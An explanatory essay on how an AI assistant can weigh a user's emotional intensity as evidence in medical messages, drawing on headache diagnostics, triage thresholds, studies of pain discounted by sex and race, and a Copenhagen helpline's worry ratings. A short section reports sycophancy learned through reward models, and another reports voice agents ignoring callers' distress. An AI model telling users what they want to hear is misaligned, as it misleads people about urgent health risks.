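# How an AI assistant should weigh a user's emotional intensity: evidence or noise

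## What strong feeling in a message can and cannot tell a listener

The emotional intensity of a message is how strongly it expresses feeling, through its words, its punctuation or an emotion the writer states, apart from the facts it reports. People who bring symptoms, quarrels and crises to AI assistants write about them with very different intensity. Some exaggerate, others play things down, and many write the way they always do. An assistant has to decide how much this intensity bears on what is actually wrong.

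Suppose two people get the same headache. Both say that it began at about six, is at the back of the head and has not eased with paracetamol. One adds, "PLEASE help, this is unbearable, I'm scared I'm dying." The other adds, "Bit of a headache, probably nothing, just checking." The medical facts in the two messages are identical, but it is less obvious whether both people should get the same answer, because an answer involves three decisions. The assistant has to decide how likely a dangerous cause is, how urgently the person should act (call an ambulance now, see a doctor tomorrow or do nothing) and whether its tone should be, for example, brisk, gentle or matter-of-fact.

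A user's emotional intensity may rightly affect the tone of a reply without changing the assistant's estimate of what is wrong or how urgently the user should act. A user who is frightened by a pain should get a gentler reply even if the fear has no bearing on the pain's cause. A user who mentions the pain casually may need to reach a hospital just as fast, and the assistant can say so in plainer words. The assistant makes a mistake if it lets a soothing tone make its estimate more reassuring, or if it adopts a casual user's lack of urgency along with their manner.

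### Evidence, noise and the speaker's habits

A feature of a message is evidence if it is more probable under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the feature's probability if the serious explanation is true by its probability if that explanation is false. A feature with a ratio of 1 is noise. Carpenter, Hussain and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a review of how doctors diagnose bleeding around the brain, point out that such a ratio leaves the probability of a diagnosis unchanged. Their rule of thumb is that a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 has considerable diagnostic value.

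Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, is simplest to state in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose a headache has a 10% chance of having a serious cause, before considering how the speaker describes it. An expressive speaker says "unbearable" in 60% of serious cases and 40% of minor ones. The word is 1.5 times as likely in a serious case, so hearing it raises the odds of a serious cause from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%. A reserved speaker says "unbearable" in 30% of serious cases and 3% of minor ones. For this speaker the word is 10 times as likely in a serious case, so hearing it raises the odds to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. The reserved speaker uses the word half as often in serious cases, but it is much stronger evidence because they so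 rarely use it in minor ones.

The word's absence from the reserved speaker's message is much weaker evidence. This person leaves the word out in 70% of serious cases and 97% of minor ones, a ratio of about 0.72, so its absence lowers the probability of a serious case only from 10% to about 7%. An assistant that took calm wording as a sign of safety would misjudge most of this person's emergencies.

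The two speakers differ in their expressive baseline, which is how strongly each usually words things. A listener should read any one message against that baseline. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models interpret a speaker's statements, defines a listener on the same principle. The listener multiplies the prior probability of each state of affairs by the probability that this speaker would use those words in it. If the speaker would never use those words in some state, the listener has to rule that state out, however probable it was beforehand.

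Often the assistant doesn't know whether a user is expressive or reserved. If half of all users are expressive and half reserved, "unbearable" appears in 45% of serious cases and 21.5% of minor ones. That is a ratio of about 2.1, which puts the probability that the case is serious at about 19%. This is well below the midpoint between 14%, the figure for expressive users, and 53%, the figure for reserved ones, because expressive people use the word so much more that they make up about 88% of those who say it. Given what the assistant knows, 19% is correct, but it is somewhat too high for an expressive user and much too low for a reserved one.

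| Speaker | Says "unbearable" if serious | Says it if minor | Likelihood ratio | Probability if said | Probability if not said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Reserved | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% | 7% |
| Unknown (half and half) | 45% | 21.5% | 2.1 | 19% | 7% |

An assistant can narrow this gap by looking at how the user worded earlier, more routine requests, if it has any. It can also ask how this headache compares with the user's other headaches, since the user is the one who knows the baseline. Parents seem to make such comparisons unprompted. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, a literature review, describes Belgian interviews with the parents of 18 children who had had severe bacterial infections. The parents' judgement that this illness was different from the others stood out. The interviews cannot supply a likelihood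 ratio, though, because nobody asked how often the parents of mildly ill children think the same. Asking for a number, as a Copenhagen medical helpline did when it had callers rate their worry from 1 to 5, does not remove the need for a baseline either, since people use scales differently.

### "Worst headache of my life"

Doctors have studied how patients describe sudden headaches that might come from subarachnoid haemorrhage, a rare and often lethal bleed into the space around the brain. In *High risk clinical characteristics for subarachnoid haemorrhage in patients with acute headache*, Perry, Stiell and colleagues (2010) followed 1,999 alert patients at six Canadian hospitals whose headaches had peaked within an hour. Of these patients, 78.5% called the headache the worst of their life, but only 6.5% (130 patients) had a bleed.

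NICE's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage caused by a ruptured aneurysm* (2022), an evidence review from the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, gives both halves of the ratio for a later group of 2,131 patients. The description fitted 99.2% of the patients with a bleed and 75.6% of those without one, a ratio of about 1.3. Carpenter and colleagues put the share of this group with a bleed at 6.2%. Hearing the description raises that probability to about 8%, so it is close to noise.

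A "no" may be far more informative than a "yes". Fewer than 1% of the patients with a bleed did not have their worst headache ever, compared with 24.4% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. At that ratio, a "no" would lower the probability of a bleed from 6.2% to about 0.2%. But when Carpenter and colleagues pooled the available studies, they got a much weaker ratio of 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 14.22. That interval is compatible with a "no" almost ruling out a bleed, but also with it making one more likely. The answer can also vary with who asks. When Perry and colleagues had two physicians assess the same patient separately, the two agreed poorly on this item.

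The 0.03 should not be carried over to the user who wrote "probably nothing", because it comes from a form on which physicians recorded this item for every patient. The user volunteered the phrase, and what people volunteer depends on manners and habit as well as on pain. To get the evidential value of a denial, the assistant has to ask the question.

Doctors can also ask better questions than how severe a headache is. Bahra (2020), in *Other primary headaches*, says that severity does not help with the diagnosis and that the speed at which pain goes from nothing to its maximum does. The NICE review's committee likewise recommended taking a careful history of how quickly the headache came on and peaked. The review's figures for "thunderclap" onset, meaning pain that peaks almost instantly, yield a ratio of only about 1.5, but all the headaches in that group had peaked within an hour, so the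 ratio doesn't count what a peak within an hour already indicates. A neck that does not bend normally is stronger evidence. Doctors found this sign in 28.3% of patients with a bleed and 3.2% of those without, a ratio of nearly 9. Like the reserved speaker's "unbearable", it is usually absent even when the case is serious, but is strong evidence when it appears.

### Kinds of feeling in a message

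Exaggeration is wording stronger than the writer's own experience, as when someone calls a headache unbearable but can still cook dinner. Understatement is wording weaker than the experience, out of stoicism, embarrassment or a dislike of making a fuss. In both cases, the assistant can often get a more accurate picture by asking what the person can and cannot do at the moment. An emotional style is a habit of using capitals, exclamation marks and superlatives for any subject, from chest pain to a late parcel. It is part of the writer's baseline and need not exaggerate anything, since people who know the writer allow for it without thinking.

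A stated emotion is a report about the writer. It can be true and still have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence about the claim in question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) takes a request for an article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax and adds an opening sentence in which the user complains of "a deep, sorrowful ache". The user may well be sad, but that has no bearing on whether astronauts reached the moon. Medical messages are rarely this clear-cut, because "I'm terrified" could be a habit of speech, or it could mean that the pain is unlike any the writer has had before.

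Feeling can also matter in itself, whatever it implies about the cause. Someone too panicked to drive needs different advice from a calm person with the same headache, and when a user writes of wanting to die, the feeling itself is the emergency. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) tested voice agents, AI systems that take phone calls and carry out requests, on cases like these. In most of the 183 scenarios, the caller's words stay the same but the sound of the call changes, and the correct action changes with it. One caller tells a debt collector, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." By default, the agent should take the payment. If the caller is sobbing, it should switch to a hardship review, even though the debt is the same.

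The four leading systems in that test recognised most of the cues but often carried out the routine request anyway. Mangla estimates that recognising every cue would have raised their score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always deciding correctly how to respond would have raised it by 0.28. When the systems had recognised acute alarm, such as panic or grief, they acted on the words alone 6% of the time, compared with 52% for quieter states such as resignation or confusion. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the voices were mostly synthetic and Mangla chose this analysis after looking at the data, but the direction is still worrying for people who understate their feelings.

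### When to escalate

A probability does not settle urgency until someone puts a price on the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of a serious cause. If the assistant advises waiting, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it escalates, that is, recommends more urgent care, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal at the action threshold, and above it the assistant should escalate:

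threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe the original medical threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Doctors also do something like this intuitively. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty about a suspicious lung lesion before starting chemotherapy.

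Suppose missing a serious cause is four times as bad as spending a needless evening in an emergency department. Going is then the better choice when the chance of a serious cause is above 20%. For the expressive speaker who says "unbearable", the chance is 14%, so they can wait for an appointment. For the reserved speaker, it is 53%, so they should go now. An assistant that doesn't know how strongly each speaker usually talks would estimate 19% for both and send neither.

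Most people would consider a missed brain haemorrhage worse than four wasted evenings. For the decision to go on to angiography, a scan of the blood vessels, Carpenter and colleagues set the risk at 0.02 and the benefit of an immediate diagnosis at 0.8, though they concede that such estimates are somewhat arbitrary. These figures give a threshold of 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, and make one miss as bad as 40 false alarms. Sending someone to hospital will have different downsides from ordering angiography. But if the right threshold is near 2.4%, every probability in the table is above it. Both people with the headache should then see a doctor urgently, however they worded their messages, and the intensity should affect only the tone of the reply. Wording should affect how urgent the advice is mainly when the probability is near the threshold.

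Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and overtriage means recommending more. Lowering the threshold for recommending urgent care reduces undertriage but increases overtriage, which exposes people to radiation from unnecessary scans and lengthens waits in crowded departments. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee recommends undertriage of at most 5% and suggests that overtriage of up to 35% may be acceptable, but no inclusive trauma system currently achieves both. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* adapts such figures to an AI symptom guide, with limits of under 5% for undertriage of urgent cases, under 15% for undertriage of non-urgent ones and under 30% for overtriage. These limits come from neighbouring fields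 because no single authoritative standard exists for advice given at a distance.

### Sycophancy

An assistant can also err through sycophancy, the researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The user who wrote "probably nothing" is partly asking for agreement, and an assistant that agrees may treat the problem as less urgent than it is. The frightened user may want reassurance or confirmation that the fear is justified, and either reply can be false.

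Developers train assistants by showing people, or another AI model, two replies to the same message and asking which is better. They use those choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. If the judges tend to prefer soothing or agreeable replies to correct but unwelcome ones, the assistant learns to soothe and agree. Training for a kinder manner can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training also led models to make more errors and be more sycophantic.

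## How clinicians discount pain reported by women and minority patients

A listener who doesn't know how strongly someone usually expresses themselves may guess from the group that person seems to belong to. A listener who believes that women exaggerate their pain more than men do will take a woman's "unbearable" less seriously than a man's. Hospital records are a good place to look for the effects of this habit because they include both the pain patients report and the treatment they get.

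### The same pain score, less treatment

Emergency staff commonly ask patients to rate their pain on a scale where 10 is the worst possible pain. In *Sex bias in pain management decisions*, Guzikevits, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2024) examined 21,851 discharge notes for patients who came to emergency departments in Israel and the United States with pain. In Israel, 38% of the women and 47% of the men received a painkiller prescription. In the United States, the figures were 26% and 31%, according to King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* (2024). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's reported score and for many features of the patient, the physician and the department. It appeared at every pain score and every age, and with both male and female physicians. Since the gap remains among patients who reported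 the same score, worse pain among the men cannot explain it unless men and women use the scale differently.

Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score, which may itself affect her treatment. *Pain assessment and management of adult patients in the Swedish EMS*, a study of a national ambulance registry, found that women reported more intense pain than men but that crews assessed men's pain more often. Crews were more likely to give painkillers to patients whose pain they had assessed.

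The largest recent set of records comes from German rescue helicopters, each of which carries an emergency physician. Schmidt, Busch and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,888 missions flown between January 2012 and June 2025 in *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*. Women and men had the same average initial pain score, 4.94. Crews gave opioids, the strongest class of painkiller, to 50.0% of women and 57.1% of men, and gave a painkiller of any kind to 62.0% of women and 66.9% of men. Women got less treatment whether their pain was mild, moderate or severe, and whether the physician was a woman or a man. The gap existed even though the service already had written protocols that based treatment on the patient's score.

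Women may also wait longer for pain relief. Walker, Pennicott and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, reviewed 708 visits to the Royal Melbourne Hospital in April 2024. Among patients who got a painkiller, women waited a median of 75 minutes for the first dose and men 59, though their average pain scores were close (5.8 and 6.0). Australian guidance recommends 30 minutes. About four in five patients of each sex got a painkiller, but 25% of the men and 16% of the women got a drug by injection or drip. This evidence is weaker than the helicopter records because it covers one hospital for one month, the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the patients, and the confidence interval for the 16-minute gap runs from about 1 minute to 31.

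The findings on heart-related chest pain are harder to interpret. Druck, Al Kurdi and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Relief*, studied 2,168 patients at the University of Utah Hospital whose blood tests showed signs of heart damage. A slightly higher share of women than men got morphine (43.6% against 42.0%), but after statistical adjustment, men's odds of getting it were 28% higher than women's. Nitroglycerin, a drug that eases heart pain by widening blood vessels, probably explains much of the reversal. Men got it more often (48.7% against 37.6%), and patients who had taken it were much less likely to get morphine afterwards.

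The adjustment also accounted for triage, in which staff sort patients by urgency. They put 51.0% of the men and 35.8% of the women in the top two levels. Because staff decided both the triage levels and who received nitroglycerin, adjusting for these decisions can hide bias in them, or make the remaining gap look larger or smaller than it is. There was no gap for fentanyl, another opioid. The researchers had no pain scores, so they could not tell whether staff had doubted what the patients said.

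*Age and gender disparities in administration of opioid for cardiac chest pain* (Awad, Abushanab and colleagues, 2025) covers the same hospital in overlapping years but also splits the patients by age. Women over 57 were the least likely to get morphine (34.2%) and younger women the most likely (52.0%), with both groups of men in between, so an average for all women can hide a large difference between age groups. After adjustment, younger women were no longer more likely than men to get morphine, but the estimate for them was very imprecise.

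### "Brave men" and "emotional women"

Records show what clinicians did but not what they thought of the patient's report, so Guzikevits and colleagues gave 109 nurses a short written case about a patient with back pain who rated it 9 out of 10. Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024) reports that the two versions of the case differed only in whether the patient was a woman or a man. The nurses judged the woman's pain to be less intense. They knew how she had rated it, so they were in effect discounting her report.

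The researchers attribute this to a belief that women exaggerate their pain. *“Brave Men” and “Emotional Women”* (Samulowitz, Gremyr and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 77 articles, mostly on chronic pain, and found that this belief is part of a wider pair of stereotypes. The articles presented men as stoics who tolerate pain, deny it and put off seeing a doctor, and women as more sensitive and quicker to complain. Some clinicians thought that women with unexplained pain were hysterical or had made it up.

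These expectations can lead a clinician to draw different conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose a man and a woman both cry out when a doctor presses on the abdomen. A doctor who expects men to hide pain will think the man's pain must be severe. If the same doctor expects women to cry out at very little, the woman's cry will seem to reflect her temperament and reveal little about her abdomen. This reasoning would be sound if the doctor knew that the man was usually reserved and the woman usually expressive, but the doctor has only guessed this from their sex.

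Brian Earp and colleagues showed 264 adults the same video of a child having a finger-prick blood test, The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported. Those who thought the child was a boy rated the pain at 50.42 out of 100 on average, and those who thought it was a girl rated it at 45.90. The difference vanished once the researchers controlled for the belief that boys are more stoic. The effect may be less reliable with children than with adults, though. In the review *Medical student perceptions of gender and pain*, eight of nine studies found that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived the pain, and the exception used a video of a child having blood taken.

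Strong feeling can even count against the patient. Samulowitz and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which clinicians' doubt about a patient's pain adds to the patient's distress, which clinicians then take as a reason for more doubt. Clinicians tend to attribute pain that comes with distress to psychological causes, especially when the patient voices the distress.

Composure did not reliably help either. Some women said that doctors mistrusted them because they looked too well to be ill, while others felt that doctors found them unreliable because they did not look good enough. A doctor cannot be right to count both against a patient, because a sign and its absence cannot both make real pain less probable.

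These beliefs seem to affect the care clinicians recommend. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (Wilford, Mena-Iturriaga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 3,694 clinicians and students. Clinicians tended to see women's pain as more exaggerated, more emotional in origin and less credible than men's, and recommended psychological treatment to women more often. But only two of the studies used real patients. Samulowitz and colleagues searched for articles with terms such as "gender bias", which may have missed studies that found no difference. They also concede that the evidence of measurable bias in treatment was less extensive and less consistent.

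### False beliefs about Black patients' bodies

A clinician can also discount a patient's pain without thinking that the patient exaggerates. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) looked at the belief that Black people's bodies are tougher. They cite an earlier study of broken arms and legs in which 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients got painkillers, although the two groups had reported similar pain. In another study they cite, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

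Hoffman and colleagues first asked 92 white American adults without medical training to judge 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, of which four were true and 11 were false. About 73% thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. All the participants also rated how much pain a Black or a white person would feel in 18 situations, such as slamming a hand in a car door. Those who accepted more of the false statements gave the Black person lower ratings than the white person, while those who accepted few showed no difference.

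The researchers then studied 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). About half accepted at least one false statement, and a quarter of the residents thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin. Each participant read two cases, a kidney stone and a broken ankle, with one patient Black and the other white. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment, which the researchers marked as accurate or not.

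Participants who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were about 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient. Participants who accepted few of the statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, but their recommendations were equally accurate for both patients. Across the whole sample, the trainees did not underrate the Black patient's pain, although people often cite this study as showing that medical trainees do.

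Trainees with more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower relative to the white patient's, mainly because they rated the white patient's pain higher than other trainees did. Their ratings of the Black patient barely differed from those of other trainees. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may reflect extra sympathy for the trainees' own group. If so, an assistant that only raised its estimates for Black patients would leave the inflated estimates for white patients uncorrected.

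A clinician who believes a patient exaggerates gives the patient's words less weight, which in Bayes' rule means a lower likelihood ratio. A clinician who believes the patient's body is tougher starts with a lower prior probability of severe pain, and so can underestimate the pain even while thinking the patient perfectly honest. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found racial bias of this second kind among both white and Black Americans, including nurses. They trace it to a belief that people with lower status and harder lives feel less pain.

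### Other explanations for the gap

Fear of side effects such as nausea or slowed breathing may lead clinicians to withhold opioids from a woman even when they believe her pain score, but it does not account for all the findings. The helicopter records partly fit this explanation. The gap was wider for opioids (7.1 percentage points) than for painkillers of any kind (4.9 points), so somewhat more women than men got only a milder drug. But Schmidt and colleagues note that a patient's sex does not by itself significantly change the risk of disturbed breathing. In the Israeli and American records, women also got fewer prescriptions for non-opioid painkillers, which a fear of opioids cannot explain. The nurses in the written case were judging how much pain the patient had, which does not depend on a drug's side effects.

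More opioids do not always mean better care. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany*, a review of racism and pain, reports an American study in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to get opioids alone. White patients more often got a combination of drugs, which controls pain better and carries less risk of dependence. Counting only opioid doses would therefore have made the Black patients look better treated.

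Differences in diagnosis explain more of the gap. In the helicopter records, 61.4% of the men but only 51.4% of the women had injuries, and injured patients were much more likely to get opioids. Women's unadjusted odds of getting an opioid were about 25% lower than men's, but only about 10% lower after Schmidt and colleagues adjusted for injury, severity, age and the physician's sex. Most of the raw gap is therefore associated with differences between the cases, although a physician's rating of severity may itself reflect some bias. Schmidt and colleagues call the remaining effect modest and the difference for an individual patient small. Written cases avoid this problem because both versions describe the same complaint.

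The hardest explanation to rule out is that the groups report pain differently. Samulowitz and colleagues describe biological differences in how women and men respond to pain, and they also note that many boys learn to put up with pain while many girls learn to talk about it. Hoffman and colleagues note that Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients. If a woman's 7 usually meant the same experience as a man's 6, giving women less medication at the same score might be right on average. Hospital records cannot settle this because their only measures of pain are what patients say and what staff think of it.

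A difference in average pain scores is not enough to justify discounting the higher-scoring group's reports. That group may describe the same pain more strongly, or it may be in more pain and need more treatment. The difference can also depend on the situation. In one experiment that Samulowitz and colleagues describe, women kept a hand in very cold water for less time than men. When the experimenters told everyone beforehand that the typical man or woman lasts 30 seconds, the differences in tolerance and in pain ratings disappeared. A fixed correction for sex would have been wrong in at least one of the two conditions.

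Some studies find no discount. In 1995, Raftery and colleagues found that women in an American emergency department reported more pain and got more medication. Wilford and colleagues cite this as the only study in their review in which clinicians found women's greater pain credible. It was also one of the two that used real patients. *Increased analgesia administration in emergency medicine after implementation of revised guidelines* studied a Dutch emergency department where nurses gave painkillers under a protocol based on pain ratings, and found that men and women had a similar chance of treatment.

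*Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* likewise found that no characteristic of the patient or the physician independently predicted when physicians would underestimate pain. It also argues that the physicians were probably more objective than the patients, because the patients whose pain they had underestimated all improved. That argument is less convincing, since a patient whose pain really was a 9 can also improve.

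Women in the helicopter study had received fewer painkillers, but by the time the crew handed them over, their pain had fallen as much as the men's. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the inequity lies mainly in the decision to start or step up treatment. Women may also have needed less medication for the same relief, or splints and careful positioning may have eased some of their pain. The crews may also have recorded the later scores inaccurately. If women did get equal relief with fewer drugs, the gap did less harm than the prescription figures suggest.

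Together, the written cases are good evidence that some clinicians discount a woman's report of pain because she is a woman. The hospital records show that women often get less treatment, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to clinicians not believing them.

### Testimonial injustice

Such a patient suffers what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker describes this as what happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The central cases involve prejudice about a social identity, such as race or sex. Honest mistakes do not count, such as when a doctor disbelieves a truthful patient because the chart wrongly says that the patient has lied before.

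Fricker holds that this wrongs people as knowers, meaning as people who can tell others something true. Pain is an especially clear case because only the patient feels it, and she often has no proof beyond her own report. *Patient Perceptions About Opioid Risk Communications* draws on the accounts of patients in a clinical trial, and everyone who described discrimination was a woman. Clinicians asked one of them to prove that she could not walk. Two others believed that clinicians took them for drug-seekers. A patient in that position is no longer trusted to describe her own body, and she may also go without treatment.

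A hearer can be prejudiced without being hostile or aware of it. On Fricker's account, a stereotype can shape how credible someone seems to a hearer who would reject that stereotype if asked. This fits the evidence on race, since Hoffman and colleagues report that, with one exception, earlier studies found no link between people's racial attitudes and their bias in judging or treating pain.

Not every gap in treatment is a testimonial injustice. A physician who accepts a woman's pain rating of 8 but withholds morphine out of an exaggerated fear of side effects treats her unequally without doubting her word. The nurses who read the back-pain case come closest to meeting Fricker's definition, because they gave the patient's explicit report less weight when the patient was a woman. Whether they were prejudiced depends on how they formed the belief that women exaggerate and whether they would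 abandon it if shown contrary evidence. Someone could reply that they were only making a sensible correction for a real difference between the sexes.

### Why a group-wide discount fails the individual

Suppose that reply is right about the averages. In the headache example, keep the same expressive and reserved speakers and the same 10% chance of a serious cause. Assume, for illustration, that 70% of women and 30% of men are expressive, and the rest are reserved.

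Women would then say "unbearable" in 51% of serious cases (0.7 × the expressive rate of 60% + 0.3 × the reserved rate of 30%) and about 29% of minor ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Men would say it in 39% of serious cases and 14% of minor ones, a ratio of about 2.8. The word would therefore be weaker evidence of a serious case from a woman than from a man.

| What the listener knows about the speaker | Likelihood ratio of "unbearable" | Probability of a serious cause |
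|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | 19% |
| A woman | 1.8 | 16% |
| A man | 2.8 | 24% |
| An expressive woman or man | 1.5 | 14% |
| A reserved woman or man | 10 | 53% |

If the threshold for going to hospital is 20%, as before, a listener who judges by sex will send every man who says "unbearable" and no woman who does. Out of 1,000 women with headaches, 300 are reserved, and about 17 of those will use the word. Nine of the 17 have a serious cause, but the listener sends none of them to hospital. The same listener sends an expressive man whose chance of a serious cause is 14%, which is below the threshold.

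If the listener knows only the speaker's sex, and the assumed shares are correct, 16% is the right probability for a woman who says "unbearable". But knowing that she is a woman moves the estimate only from 19% to 16%, while knowing her own baseline can move it to 53%. Once the listener knows her baseline, her sex adds no information in this example, because reserved women and reserved men use the word in the same way. A listener who can ask "Is this unlike your usual headaches?" has much less reason to guess from the speaker's sex.

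When clinicians judge pain by a stereotype, they harm the patients who least fit it. A complaint from a woman who rarely complains is strong evidence, but the clinician treats it as weak because of how other women talk. This error is harder to defend than a random one because it always falls on the same people.

Real clinicians also know less than this listener, who at least knows the shares. Nobody gave the nurses in the back-pain case a measured figure for how much women overstate a 9. A clinician who takes a point off every woman's score takes it equally from women who exaggerate, women who are accurate and women who have already played their pain down. Adding a point to every woman's score to make up for past bias would have the same defect. Schmidt and colleagues instead recommend using the same treatment thresholds for both sexes and regularly checking whether crews follow them.

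### Pain and race in language models

A language model could learn from the medical writing and patient records in its training data to discount a whole group's reports of pain. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, examined Hoffman's questions in language models. They compared the models with a human baseline on racial differences in pain assessment and on false beliefs about race and biology.

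It makes sense to test a model for both false beliefs and biased pain ratings, because it might deny that Black people have thicker skin when asked directly and still rate a Black patient's pain lower in a case description. The reverse could also happen. Hoffman and colleagues found that false beliefs and biased ratings went together in trainees, but they may not in a model. Treatment advice needs a separate check, since trainees with few false beliefs rated Black and white patients' pain differently but made equally accurate treatment recommendations for both.

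A researcher testing whether a model discounts emotional intensity by group would have to vary both the patient and the wording. Suppose a model gives a man a 10% chance of a serious cause when he describes his headache calmly and 30% when he calls it unbearable, while the figures for a woman are 18% and 22%. Both average 20%, so comparing only the averages would reveal no bias, even though the word "unbearable" adds 20 percentage points for the man and 4 for the woman. Researchers have varied patients' race and sex in a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, and have examined errors for female patients when messages are reworded. An assistant may have this problem even if users never state their race or sex, since the model can guess them from a name, a dialect or a mention of pregnancy.

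## Callers' self-rated worry at a Copenhagen medical helpline

To judge whether clinicians are right to discount strong feeling, we need to know how often it accompanies serious illness. Some of the best figures come from a medical helpline in Copenhagen. Before callers spoke to anyone, the helpline asked how worried they were, and researchers then used Denmark's national hospital register to find out what happened to each patient.

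Medical Helpline 1813 handles about a million calls a year from a region of 1.8 million people. It is for urgent problems that do not seem life-threatening, as emergencies have a separate number. The call-handlers, mostly nurses, can advise self-care, a visit to the caller's own doctor or a trip to hospital, and can send an ambulance. *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) covers calls from 24 January to 9 February 2017. People waiting in the queue heard a recorded request to rate their worry about the situation from 1 (minimal) to 5 (maximum), a rating the researchers call the degree-of-worry. The caller could be the patient or a close relative or friend.

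The researchers counted an admission if a hospital stay of at least 24 hours began within 48 hours of the call. By that measure, hospitals admitted 581 of the 11,338 patients, or 5.1%.

### What the ratings predicted

Admission was more common when callers rated their worry higher. Each odds ratio is the odds of admission at a given rating divided by the odds at a rating of 1. The crude ratios are unadjusted, and the fully adjusted ones account for the patient's age, sex and other illnesses, the broad reason for the call, and whether the caller was the patient.

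| Rating | Callers | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted for age and sex | Fully adjusted | Share admitted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,073 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 2% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2,396 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 2% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4,088 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | about 4% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2,283 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | about 9% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 11.3% | 2.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The values for a rating of 5 come from an actual count of 170 admissions among 1,500 callers. The values for the other ratings are approximations derived from the crude odds ratios.

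The odds ratio of 6.1 makes a 5 sound more informative than it is, because it compares the most worried callers with the least worried. A call-handler who is about to hear a rating needs to know how far a 5 should move the estimate for an ordinary caller, and the likelihood ratio gives that:

share of admitted patients with a rating of 5 = 170 ÷ 581 = 29.3%

share of other patients with a rating of 5 = 1,330 ÷ 10,757 = 12.4%

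likelihood ratio = 29.3 ÷ 12.4 ≈ 2.4

By Bayes' rule, a worry rating of 5 raises the average caller's risk of admission from 5.1% to 11.3%. A call-handler can also apply the likelihood ratio to callers whose risk is not average. If a caller's age and symptoms suggest a 1% risk, a 5 raises it to about 2.3%, and if they suggest 20%, to about 37%. This assumes that both callers mean the same thing by a 5, which they may not.

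A ratio of 2.4 is evidence, and clearly better than the 1.3 for "worst headache of my life". But hospitals did not admit 1,330 of the 1,500 patients whose callers were most worried, or almost nine in ten. Most of the patients they did admit (411 of 581) had a caller who gave a rating below 5, and about a third had a caller who gave a rating of 3 or lower.

Low ratings were at least as informative as high ones. A rating of 1 or 2 has a likelihood ratio of about a third, which lowers the risk from 5.1% to a little under 2%. A low rating answers a direct question, so it is stronger evidence than the absence of a word that a reserved speaker might leave out anyway.

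At the 20% threshold in the headache example, a rating of 5 from an average caller is not enough to justify urgent care. At a 2.4% threshold, an average caller is already above the threshold, and only a rating of 1 or 2 would change the decision by making urgent care seem unnecessary. Relying on those low ratings would be risky, since callers gave a 1 or a 2 for about 60 of the 581 admitted patients. Thilsted, Folke and colleagues (2021), in *Possible associations between callers' degree-of-worry and their socioeconomic status*, raise the same concern about low ratings and say that the scale should not be used alone.

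Age explains some of the crude association. Thilsted and colleagues found that 57.5% of callers over 80 rated their worry 4 or 5, compared with 29.5% of those aged 18 to 30, and older people also go into hospital more often. Adjusting for age and sex alone lowers the odds ratio for a rating of 5 from 6.1 to 4.0. A call-handler who knows the patient is 85 should therefore raise the estimated risk of hospitalisation after a high rating by less than the crude figures suggest.

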